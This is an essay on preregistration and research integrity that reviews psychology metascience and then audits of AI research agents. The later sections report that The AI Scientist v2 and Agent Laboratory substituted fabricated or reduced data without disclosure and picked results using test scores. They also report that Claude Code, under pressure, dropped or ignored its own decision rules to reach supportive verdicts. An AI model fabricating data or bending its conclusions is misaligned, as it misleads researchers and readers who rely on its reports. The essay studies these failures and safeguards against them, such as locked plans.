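The pattern suggests that review and the promise to publish account for most of the drop in positive results, but the last column makes that hard to establish. Van den Akker and colleagues counted almost every test in the papers without a plan, including minor ones, which probably lowered the 68%. Their estimate is also imprecise. The 99% confidence interval corresponds to a positive share of roughly 55% to 79% for the preregistered studies, so a plan might still lower the rate by ten points. Self-selection affects this study too, because researchers choose whether to preregister.

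*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues (2021) that measured quality instead of counting results. In the study, 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They scored each paper on eight criteria before learning the results, seven after learning them and four after finishing the paper. The Registered Reports scored much higher on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria.

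The reviewers were only partly blind to the format, but the results held among those who were sceptical of it or neutral. About half of the pairs shared an author or a journal, which removes some of the self-selection but not all, since an author may choose the format for their best-planned study. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational, although the organisation promotes the format.

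### Deviations that authors did not disclose

Ordinary preregistration may also make little difference because authors often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by declaring that a plan existed, and nobody reviewed the plan. The 23 articles came with 38 plans, but the team had to set aside 11, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked something basic, such as a sample size or a statistical model.

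They compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six items. Two studies had no deviations, and one disclosed all of its deviations. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies). The count is probably an undercount, because the team gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. For instance, they did not count it as a deviation if a plan listed possible predictors and the article settled on some of them.

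Later, larger studies found much the same. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, in *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), checked 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. Plans did not improve over time, although longer templates usually led to more complete plans. Vaccaro has since drafted a template for experiments on AI systems. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 registrations with those in the articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18% changed the predicted direction of one.

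Some of these deviations are harmless. In one study, the researchers had planned to test 80 children and recruited one extra by mistake, which they reported. The deviations also don't clearly favour the authors, since hypotheses that authors had added or changed were not demonstrably more likely to be significant. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, in which van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues summarise their work, concludes that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking". Their data support only the weaker claim that preregistration has not visibly reduced positive results, because nobody knows how much p-hacking there was in the matched papers.

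Van den Akker and colleagues' comparison of 193 pairs is a good example of how to deviate from a plan. They had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but realised afterwards that this made the comparison unfair and dropped them. They reported the change and showed that the results were almost identical with and without those hypotheses.

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and tried to replicate one another's findings, and 86% of the replications succeeded. The authors credited careful practices such as large samples and preregistration. They included the reformers Brian Nosek, who co-founded the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

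Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the project's records and objected that its plans did not include the analysis behind the headline claim. The project had set out to test whether effects shrink as researchers repeat the experiments. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors said that the analyses supporting the title's claim had not been preregistered, although the article stated otherwise, and that people who already knew the data had chosen the measures and analyses. The project's researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other parts of the criticism.

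The project did have preregistrations, but reviewers at a leading journal missed the mismatch. An agent could easily create the same problem by preregistering every experiment, following each plan exactly, and then opening its report with an average across experiments that no plan mentioned.

### Weak theories and severe tests

Some critics argue that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test can teach us about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the prediction. Suppose someone believes that models become sycophantic because people reward agreement during training, and predicts that the new fine-tuning method will reduce sycophancy. If sycophancy falls, they count that as support, and if it doesn't, they can say the method left too much of the old training in place. Because the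 theory fits both results, writing the prediction down first does not make the experiment a test of the theory. Szollosi and Chris Donkin argued in 2021 that psychology's replication failures are better explained by theories flexible enough to fit any result than by a blurred line between exploratory and confirmatory work.

Another worry is that the label "exploratory" makes a revised idea look second-rate, even though theories improve when researchers revise their ideas after surprising data. Van den Akker and colleagues mention a similar fear, that restrictive plans will produce dull papers with no room for unexpected discoveries.

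Berna Devezer, who helped to expose the problems in the Protzko paper, also questions the statistical argument for preregistration. *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), which she co-wrote, shows mathematically that, contrary to what reformers often say, researchers can validly use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it if the calculation accounts for how the data influenced the choice. Adaptive trials rely on the same principle. But researchers need to know what they would have chosen if the data had been different, and they rarely do. This may be easier to find out for an AI agent, because someone can rerun it many times on shuffled data and count how often it reports an effect.

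The usual defence of preregistration comes from Daniël Lakens, who co-wrote the paper that reported the 44% finding. He draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is a test that a false claim would probably fail. One planned test at the 5% level is severe. Reporting whichever of the 36 paths passed is a much less severe test, yet the two write-ups could look identical. Lakens argued in 2019 that a preregistered plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, but does not itself make the test severe. *Registered Reports* (Scheel, 2020) makes a similar case for the reviewed format, in which a hypothesis has to survive a process that is very good at finding flaws.

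This is a good reply to the charge that preregistration is pointless, but it does not fully answer Szollosi and colleagues, because severely testing a prediction does not severely test the theory if the two are only loosely connected. Gerald Haeffel (2022) argues in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that open-science reforms are necessary but insufficient, since a field could make all its findings replicable and still fail to accumulate knowledge. Registered Reports do better here than a registry entry, because stage 1 reviewers can ask how the prediction follows from the theory. Researchers can still revise the theory, but testing the revised version in another Registered Report means going through stage 1 again, which typically takes several months.

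### Machine learning tries the format

A delay of several months is a serious drawback in machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at annual conferences and want to publish first. In 2020 Luca Bertinetto, João Henriques, Samuel Albanie and others nevertheless ran a preregistration workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Researchers submitted proposals with an idea and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers chose which proposals to accept, and the accepted researchers then ran their experiments and wrote up the results. A second workshop followed at NeurIPS in 2021, and the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* published the papers from both.

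The workshops showed that machine-learning researchers can work this way, though the authors were volunteers. The workshops had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the format made the results more reliable. The main conference kept its single round of review.

Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked for Registered Reports in AI journals for his column *The Case Against Registered Reports* (2021). None of the top 20 journals offered them, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, which accepts Registered Reports in every field, and found none about AI.

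Despite the title, he concludes that he cannot build a case against the format and that AI journals should support it. He considers several possible excuses. One is that AI research is mostly theoretical, but he and a colleague had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. Another is that the research is already rigorous, but he cites failures to reproduce published gains in recommender systems, reinforcement learning and image generation.

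He accepts some limits. The format suits only experiments that test a hypothesis, so it makes no sense for exploratory work. It slows research, which matters when someone else may publish the same idea first. It also fits poorly with a conference that has one deadline a year, because authors might have a plan accepted and then fail to finish the experiments in time.

Slow review is a bigger problem when agents do the research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of journals aimed to complete the first round of stage 1 review in seven days, with almost 900 volunteer reviewers. Even that is hundreds of times longer than the agents' analyses took in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Supporters of Registered Reports have also proposed that reviewers watch a project online and approve each new step, but the agent would still have to wait for them. It is more realistic to let the agent explore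 freely and have people review only the plan for the final test. That would fit Gundersen's view that the format is for confirmatory experiments.

Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, considered a registry for his field in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would register their protocols in advance, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results, including negative ones. This would help people avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results, more than any person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

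Scher's most distinctive worry is that an experiment might reveal a dangerous capability or a way around a safety measure, which researchers should not have to publish just because they earlier promised to. But if they register a study and then publish nothing, others may infer that they found something. Leaving hazardous topics out of the registry has a similar problem, because a novice could find those topics by looking for the gaps. Scher admits that this last argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field.

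An embargo on the plan would help only until publication. A lab could instead publish only a hash of its plan, but then other researchers couldn't tell from the entry what the lab was trying, so the registry would lose much of its value for coordination.

Scher also lists more ordinary problems. A failed experiment is weak evidence unless the researchers were competent, so someone would have to review the entries, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Some safety work would stay private anyway. Writing up negative results takes effort for little reward, although agents could now do much of the writing. Scher concludes that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea" and suggests simpler steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

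## Two coding agents that wrote plans and then analysed the same data

A research agent can write a plan and run the study in a single session. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Given a machine-learning task, either agent can draft its own plan, run the experiments and write the paper without human involvement.

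### Research agents working unsupervised

The auditors invented a task that neither system could have seen in its training data, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. In one test they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something had gone wrong.

The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It had not looked at the test labels, but in these four runs and one other it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason.

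Both systems also try several experiments and carry the best one forward. To find out how they chose it, the auditors took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A sound selection step would ignore the change, because researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end. The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training results in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never picked the one with the worst training results before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory shifted less, picking the experiment with the best training results in 78.5% of trials before and 43.5% after. Both systems were therefore using test scores to choose, which automates the old machine-learning habit of reporting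 the best of many runs.

Shah presented the work at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly and hid all but the best run, but the preprint supports a milder version of both claims. The systems did invent data without always saying so, but the recorded reason is speed. The selection test shows that the systems prefer high test scores, but it did not measure how many finished papers concealed weaker runs.

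The auditors also looked for selective reporting of metrics. They found no sign that either system favoured metrics that made its results look better, but the choices were arbitrary. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the two metrics defined in the task description and used others, including some it had devised itself. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the description listed first. Naming a metric in a prompt therefore does not fix which metric the system will report.

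Such substitutions are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects contained one of four faults. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It still flagged 30% of the clean projects. The auditors had planted some of the faults themselves, so real ones may be harder to spot.

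### The plans and what held the agents to them

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents and required each one to write a plan first. They asked the agents whether immigration lowers public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits, a question Miao and colleagues also used. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had answered it from the same international surveys, with estimates that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

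Alizadeh and colleagues gave the surveys and country statistics to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running the model Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the whole study 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. In each run it had to:

1. write a plan of up to 750 words, without running any analysis
2. carry out the plan exactly as written, apart from minor changes and documented deviations
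3. conclude that the evidence supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it.

The instructions listed eleven things the plan had to specify, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity analyses (reruns under different assumptions). The list did not include a decision rule.

Each agent therefore wrote its own lock, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. The agent had a command line and the data from the start, so it could have run regressions before writing the plan or edited the plan afterwards. (CONFIRM, by contrast, stores the plan where the agent cannot edit it after seeing the data.)

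The plans also reflected each agent's habits. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In a random sample of 20 human teams, 62% of the models were logistic. Someone who asks Codex for a plan will probably get a linear one, and may never learn that most of the human models were logistic.

### Planned and delivered analyses

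Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of analyses in each plan with the number the agent or team ran. They counted the planned analyses by multiplying the number of outcomes in the plan by the number of immigration measures. There were seven possible outcomes (six survey questions and an index combining them) and three possible measures (the share of immigrants, the yearly inflow and the change in that inflow), so the maximum count was 21.

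| Group | Average planned | Delivered, relative to plan | Range delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 1.8 times | 1 to 54 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 2.6 times | 14 to 107 |
| Codex | 18.6 | About 1.0 times | 2 to 58 |

These ratios, which make Codex look the most faithful to its plans and Claude Code the least, are a poor measure of faithfulness. The planned count leaves out sensitivity analyses, such as rerunning the analysis with one country removed at a time, which 90% of Claude Code's plans included. Those reruns still count as delivered, so an agent could follow its plan exactly and score well above 1.

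Codex's clearest failures are not visible in its average: three of its runs delivered only two analyses each, although every Codex plan implied at least 14. Omitting planned analyses without disclosure is as much a deviation as adding unplanned ones without disclosure, and here it would leave most of the planned outcomes untested. The ratios also do not measure whether the planned analyses were among those delivered, which Claesen and colleagues checked item by item for psychologists.

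An agent that follows its plan still has many choices to make. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published 2014 study of the same question. Given the methods and the regression specification, the agents got the direction and significance right more than 90% of the time but rarely matched the exact numbers. When they also had the original code, they matched essentially 100%. The article and its supplement had left out four choices about preparing the data, such as how to treat a code that meant "no answer" to the income question. Depending on how an agent filled these gaps, the number of respondents in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000. A 750-word plan has the same kind of gaps, so settling every choice in advance would require locking the script.

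### From estimates to a verdict

When Alizadeh and colleagues gave neutral instructions, both agents broadly agreed with the human researchers. Most estimates were compatible with no effect (77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for the sampled human teams). Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in two of 20 runs and Codex in three, compared with eight of 72 human teams.

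Alizadeh and colleagues divide a study into two layers to explain what happened under other instructions. The design layer is the set of choices that produce the estimates, such as the measure, the sample and the statistical model. The verdict layer is turning those estimates into a conclusion about the hypothesis and reporting it faithfully. For instance, one of Claude Code's plans counted the hypothesis as supported if at least four of the six survey questions showed a significant negative effect. The same estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion under a rule that required only one.

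Alizadeh and colleagues argue that variety is useful in the design layer, because it shows how far the answer depends on the method, but that the verdict layer needs discipline. Otherwise an agent that has run 50 analyses can choose among 50 conclusions. Human researchers are not strict about the verdict layer either. Across the 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

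The researchers then changed the instructions in two ways. First, they told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance.

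This seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues, who found that agents with opposing beliefs diverged. But they looked only at the one model each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents that had a belief with agents that had none, and averaged over every model an agent ran. An agent that ran a balanced set of models and then highlighted a favourable one would look biased in the first study and neutral in the second.

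### Told to look for support

For the second change, the researchers asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The two agents responded very differently.

| Agent and instructions | Estimates significantly negative | Plans with a decision rule | Verdicts of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
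| Claude Code, told to look for support | 26.0% | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to look for support | 24.7% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code mostly leaving the decision rule out of its plans rather than loosening it. Twelve of the 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

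The omission matters, but their own numbers show that it cannot be the whole explanation. Nine of the neutral plans had no rule either, and only two of those runs found support. Three more omissions cannot account for 16 more supportive verdicts. Plans with a rule also gave little protection. Eighteen runs found support and at most 12 of them lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs that did write a rule reached the same verdict. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. (These counts come from a text search that the researchers checked by hand, and the paper gives 12 instead of 11 in one place.)

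A bigger change came at the end of the study, in how often Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Under neutral instructions, ten of 20 did. When the researchers asked for support, only two did. In three runs the agent openly loosened its standard. In one of these, it introduced a new rule after seeing the results, on the grounds that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 18 effects came from overlapping surveys and countries and would tend to point the same way even if immigration had no effect. In another run, the agent set aside a non-significant test that its own main analysis called for and used a looser count instead.

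None of Codex's neutral plans contained a decision rule, yet its verdicts stayed close to those of the human teams. When asked to support the hypothesis, it wrote more rules, and more of them accepted a significant negative effect of either the share of immigrants or the inflow as enough support. It never lowered its significance threshold. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its analysis. But positive estimates count against the hypothesis, so a steered analysis would also produce fewer of them. The intervals overlap, and 20 runs are too few to show whether the instruction had an effect.

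A plan that fixes the analysis but not the decision rule leaves the conclusion open. Writing down a rule helps, but an agent under pressure can still ignore it when writing the conclusion. It would be safer to have a person write the rule and a separate script apply it to the estimates. In the sycophancy study, the script would read the estimated fall and its confidence interval and print "support", "failure" or "no answer" before the agent wrote its conclusion.

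The pressure here came from a person. Claude Code was arguably doing what the researchers had asked, although the same instructions also told it not to tune its results. Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret the verdicts as deliberate deception. An agent's plan is usually locked to keep decisions with people, but a lock can also protect readers from the person instructing the agent if someone else controls it.

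### One dataset with a known answer

The evidence for the verdict result is narrow, as Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from one question, one wording of the request and mainly one of the two agents. The question was also unusually likely to produce this result. Most of the estimates were close to zero and some were significant in each direction, so an agent could easily describe them either way. That would be harder if the data showed a large, consistent effect or if every estimate were almost exactly zero.

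The answer was also public. The instructions told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect. The agents were not supposed to consult published results, but they could search the web without restriction. Their agreement with the human teams may therefore come partly from the instructions, a web search or their training data. This does not explain Claude Code's change of verdict, which went against the published answer.

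Twenty runs are enough to detect the large change but too few to detect the small ones. If Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of 20 neutral runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. For 18 of 20, the range is about 68% to 99%, far above the first. Codex's rise from three to five is consistent with no change in the true rate or with a sizeable one.

The human teams never received a similar request, so nobody knows whether people would have separated their estimates from their conclusions in the same way.

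### Whether coding agents p-hack

Asher and colleagues (2026) studied whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack and, broadly in agreement with Alizadeh and colleagues, found that it depends on the request. The agents tended to refuse when openly asked to p-hack, but complied when the request sounded like a legitimate question about uncertainty. Alizadeh and colleagues also made their request indirectly, by referring to defensible approaches. Asher and colleagues saw bias in the agents' reported estimates, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues saw it almost entirely in the verdicts, perhaps because they averaged over all the models.

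Thomas and colleagues cite Asher's and Luo's work as evidence that AI research systems often p-hack without human direction. The selection step in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 fits that description, but the neutral runs of Claude Code and Codex do not, since only five of 40 found support, about the same rate as among the human teams.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure in an analyst, failing to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Claude Code's neutral runs suggest it could analyse these data sensibly, so its supportive verdicts look like the second kind of failure, which a more capable model would not necessarily avoid.

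*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes using the code that agents leave behind to detect how widely they searched, then correcting the inference for that search. This could repair a p-value that an agent had picked from many, but it would do little when the estimates were ordinary and the agent misdescribed them. To catch that error, someone has to compare the conclusion with the rule.

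## CONFIRM: analysis plans the agent cannot edit after seeing data

In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code wrote decision rules and then often ignored them in its conclusions. CONFIRM (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for brain-imaging research, does not let the agent draw the conclusions. The agent turns a question into a plan, and the software locks the plan before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and checks the result against five fixed tests, called gates. If a claim fails a required gate, the system does not report it as a finding.

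### The plan and the lock

Suppose the question is whether the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that supports memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The agent has to express this as a set of fields that a program can read. A plan for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Alzheimer's disease, compared with normal cognition |
| Outcome | Volume of the hippocampus |
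| Direction | Smaller in patients |
| Covariates (variables the analysis adjusts for) | Age, sex, head size, scanning site |
| Discovery data | ADNI, a large collection of scans of older adults |
| Replication data | OASIS3, a separate collection |
| Tests declared | 1 |
| Thresholds | 5% significance, 80% power, 60% stability |
| Gates required | All five |

Before running anything, the software checks that each dataset contains the variables in the plan and that the statistical model can estimate the effect. It then stores hashes of the question, the plan and the data split. If the agent later dropped scanning site from the covariates, the plan's hash would no longer match. The agent also cannot reinterpret the plan, because the code takes its instructions from the frozen fields.

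The agent writes the plan, but Wei and colleagues wrote the gates and set their default thresholds. A plan can make the thresholds stricter.

### The five gates

| Gate | What the code checks | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Search history | Records show how the agent arrived at the claim, the agent did not use the full dataset to choose it, and the result passes after correction for the number of tests | 5% divided by the number of tests |
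| Measured confounds | The plan adjusts for every site, scanner, field-strength or software difference that is associated with the predictor | 5% |
| Power | The planned sample is large enough to detect a reference effect | 80% chance of detecting the effect size in the literature, or 0.3 standard deviations if there is none |
| Stability | The result holds in most alternative analyses | 60% of 24 analyses |
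| Replication | The effect has the same direction and is significant in every replication dataset | 5% |

These rules apply to claims about a single measure, such as hippocampal volume. Claims about patterns across many brain regions have their own versions of the rules, including a comparison of the whole pattern between datasets.

**Search history.** The software corrects for the largest of three counts: the tests the plan declares, the tests logged while the agent was choosing the claim, and the outcomes the code actually tested. Suppose the agent in the sycophancy study declared one test, but its log showed that it had first tried all 36 paths, and its final run tested three outcomes. The software would use 36, so the result would have to pass at the 0.14% significance level instead of 5%.

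This prevents an agent from lowering the penalty by declaring fewer tests than it ran, as long as the log is complete. If the history of a search is unknown, the claim fails the gate. Many existing research agents would struggle to show publicly that they meet this condition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

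**Measured confounds.** A confound is something that differs between the groups and could produce the effect by itself. For example, if one hospital scanned most of the patients and another scanned most of the healthy volunteers, a difference between the scanners could look like a difference between the groups. The code tests whether each of the four technical variables is associated with the predictor. The claim fails if any of them is and the plan does not adjust for it.

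To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 175 people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, it needs nearly 1,600. Whether a claim passes the power gate therefore depends heavily on the assumed effect size. When Wei and colleagues raised the assumed effect size from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of single-measure claims that passed rose from 17% to 99%.

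**Stability.** This gate is a small multiverse analysis with a pass mark. The code includes or omits head size, includes or omits site, treats extreme values in three ways, and uses either ordinary or robust regression, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. At least 15 must show a significant effect in the planned direction. A good plan can fail this gate if differences between sites hide a real effect until the analysis adjusts for site. At most 12 versions would then show the effect, because the other 12 omit site.

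**Replication.** The code fits the same model to each replication dataset, and the effect must pass in all of them. This rule is demanding because a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. With two such datasets, a real effect would fail the gate 36% of the time.

A user chooses one of three reporting standards before seeing results. Screen is the loosest and suits exploratory work. Replicate is for studies that have several datasets but limited power. Full requires all five gates. The software records the result of every gate, so a reader can apply a stricter standard later without rerunning the analysis.

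### Tests on claims with known flaws

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark of 489 claims that the code can test on real brain-imaging datasets. They designed 150 of these to contain a known flaw:

- In 42, site explains the apparent effect.
- In 42, the claim comes from a broad search through many possible results.
- In 42, the researchers assigned the group labels at random.
- In 21, the sample is too small.
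- In three, the effect does not replicate.

The other 339 are ordinary scientific claims, but most have no reference answer because the team could not find enough direct evidence in the literature. The main scores for scientific claims therefore use only 70 of them. The literature supports 51 of these and does not support the other 19. Three language models assessed the published evidence, and neuroimaging experts made the final decisions.

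The researchers compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. Two came from existing imaging agents. VERITAS uses a fixed rule, and NeuroClaw uses a panel of three language-model reviewers. The third was a single language model acting as judge, and the fourth was a filter that accepted any effect with an uncorrected p-value below 5% in every dataset. All four received the same evidence as CONFIRM. The comparison used the 150 flawed claims and the 46 literature claims that concern a single brain measure, because some of the alternatives have no rule for patterns across many regions.

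| Method | Flawed claims accepted (150) | Supported claims accepted (31) | Unsupported claims accepted (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| NeuroClaw, adapted | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Language-model judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| VERITAS, adapted | 38% | 65% | 40% |

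CONFIRM accepts at most 3% of the flawed claims, compared with 23 to 38% for the alternatives. But it has no clear advantage on claims from the literature. The Full standard accepts the same share of unsupported claims as the significance filter and slightly fewer supported ones. With only 46 claims, small differences could easily be due to chance.

Most of CONFIRM's advantage on flawed claims comes from the site-confounded ones. It accepted none of them, while the alternatives accepted between 79% and 100%. All but about one of the roughly 42 flawed claims that the significance filter accepted were site-confounded. The language-model reviewers accepted site-confounded claims even though their evidence included the association between site and the predictor. This is consistent with the experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which human reviewers also missed problems in written summaries of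 analyses.

CONFIRM's near-perfect score is less informative because the researchers tested it on flaws that its gates check for. One gate rejects any plan that omits a site effect, and the researchers built some of the flawed claims by omitting one. The score shows that the code works as intended, but not how often CONFIRM would accept a claim with a flaw that nobody anticipated. For example, patients often move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, which can distort measurements of brain tissue, but head movement is not among the four variables that the confound gate checks.

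Wei and colleagues also removed one gate at a time from the Full standard. Without the confound gate, it accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims, and without the replication gate, it accepted 26 points more of the claims that the literature does not support. Removing the stability gate or either part of the search-history gate changed nothing, so the benchmark provides no evidence that counting tests improved the final decisions. Other gates probably caught the same claims, since an effect found by searching through noise rarely reappears in new data. Counting may matter more in a study with no second dataset.

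### The claims that CONFIRM withheld

However, the Full standard also withheld 30 (59%) of the 51 literature-supported claims, a total that includes claims about patterns across the brain. Of the 30 withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, 73% failed the correction for multiple tests, and only 3% failed the confound gate.

One explanation is that many published findings are wrong or exaggerated. Another is that the effects are real but the second dataset was too small, or its scanners and participants too different, to show them. The replication gate cannot distinguish these explanations because it requires a significant result and does not check whether the two estimates are compatible. Wei and colleagues conclude only that the effects do not hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance. Such a failure justifies not reporting a claim as confirmed, but it is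 weak evidence that the claim is false.

Claims that CONFIRM has confirmed once often fail at least one gate when tested again. Running by itself, CONFIRM produced 289 plans and confirmed 74 of them under the Full standard. The researchers could test 65 of these on new data not used in the first decision. Only 16 (25%) passed all the gates again, although 41 (63%) passed the replication gate. Much of this drop comes from sample size, since 39 of the 65 failed the power gate on the new data and 22 of those passed every other gate. Among 144 claims that CONFIRM had withheld, only five passed all the gates on new data. The gates do separate stronger claims from weaker ones, but "confirmed" overstates what one pass establishes.

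Locking a plan also does not ensure that it is a good one. The agent still chooses the outcome, the covariates and usually the question. The researchers drew many of their claims from a set of 291 questions, 250 of which GPT-5.5 proposed. ADNI and OASIS3 are well-known public datasets with many published results, so a language model may have been trained on reports of which effects tend to appear in them. Hiding the outcome data during planning does not remove that information.

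### Revising a locked plan

Some claims fail because of an easily fixed mistake, so CONFIRM lets the agent propose new plans after a failure, in up to three rounds of five candidates each.

The code shows the agent which gate failed and which parts of the plan must stay the same. A separate program compares each candidate plan with the original and rejects it if the agent has changed the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets, the required gates or the existing covariates. The agent can add a confound if it gives a scientific reason, refine the outcome using the same kind of scan, or restrict the analysis to a subgroup from a fixed list.

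Each new analysis also makes the significance threshold stricter. If the original plan declared one test and the agent used all 15 attempts, the threshold would fall from 5% to about 0.3%. The software applies the threshold for the final number of analyses to every candidate, so one that passed in the first round can fail after the third. It then freezes the candidates that still pass and tests them on holdout data.

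Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that, among people with normal cognition, older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The original plan adjusted for sex, head size and site. CONFIRM withheld the claim because technicians had processed the scans with four versions of the FreeSurfer software, and the version was associated with the participant's age. Differences between versions could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of age.

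The agent proposed three revisions:

- One added the software version as a covariate.
- Another added the version and included only people aged 65 or over. The validating program rejected it before it ran, because that age limit was not on the list of subgroups.
- The last added the version and replaced ventricle volume with a pattern across six brain regions.

The two valid revisions passed every gate on both the search data and the holdout data. The original plan was not supported on the holdout data, but that may mean only that it failed the confound gate again, not that the effect of age disappeared. Larger ventricles in older people are well established, so the revision mostly corrected the analysis of a claim that was already likely to be true.

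In a larger test of the procedure, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the 215 claims that CONFIRM had withheld. They compared CONFIRM's diagnosis as feedback with a bare notice that the claim had failed and with a prompt for the model to critique its own analysis.

| Feedback | Candidates run | Passed on search data | Passed on holdout, of those tested | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of failure only | 3,073 | 49 | 7% | 765 |
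| Self-critique | 2,161 | 54 | 9% | 1,301 |
| CONFIRM's diagnosis | 2,971 | 70 | 17% | 653 |

The diagnosis produced more successful revisions with fewer calls to the model. But it rescued 11% of the original claims, the same share as self-critique, so the extra successes were mostly additional versions of claims that had already succeeded. About five in six of its candidates tested on holdout data failed there, even though they had passed every gate on the search data with a correction for the number of attempts. Small holdout samples may explain some of these failures, but a revised claim should still count as exploratory until it passes on data the agent has not searched.

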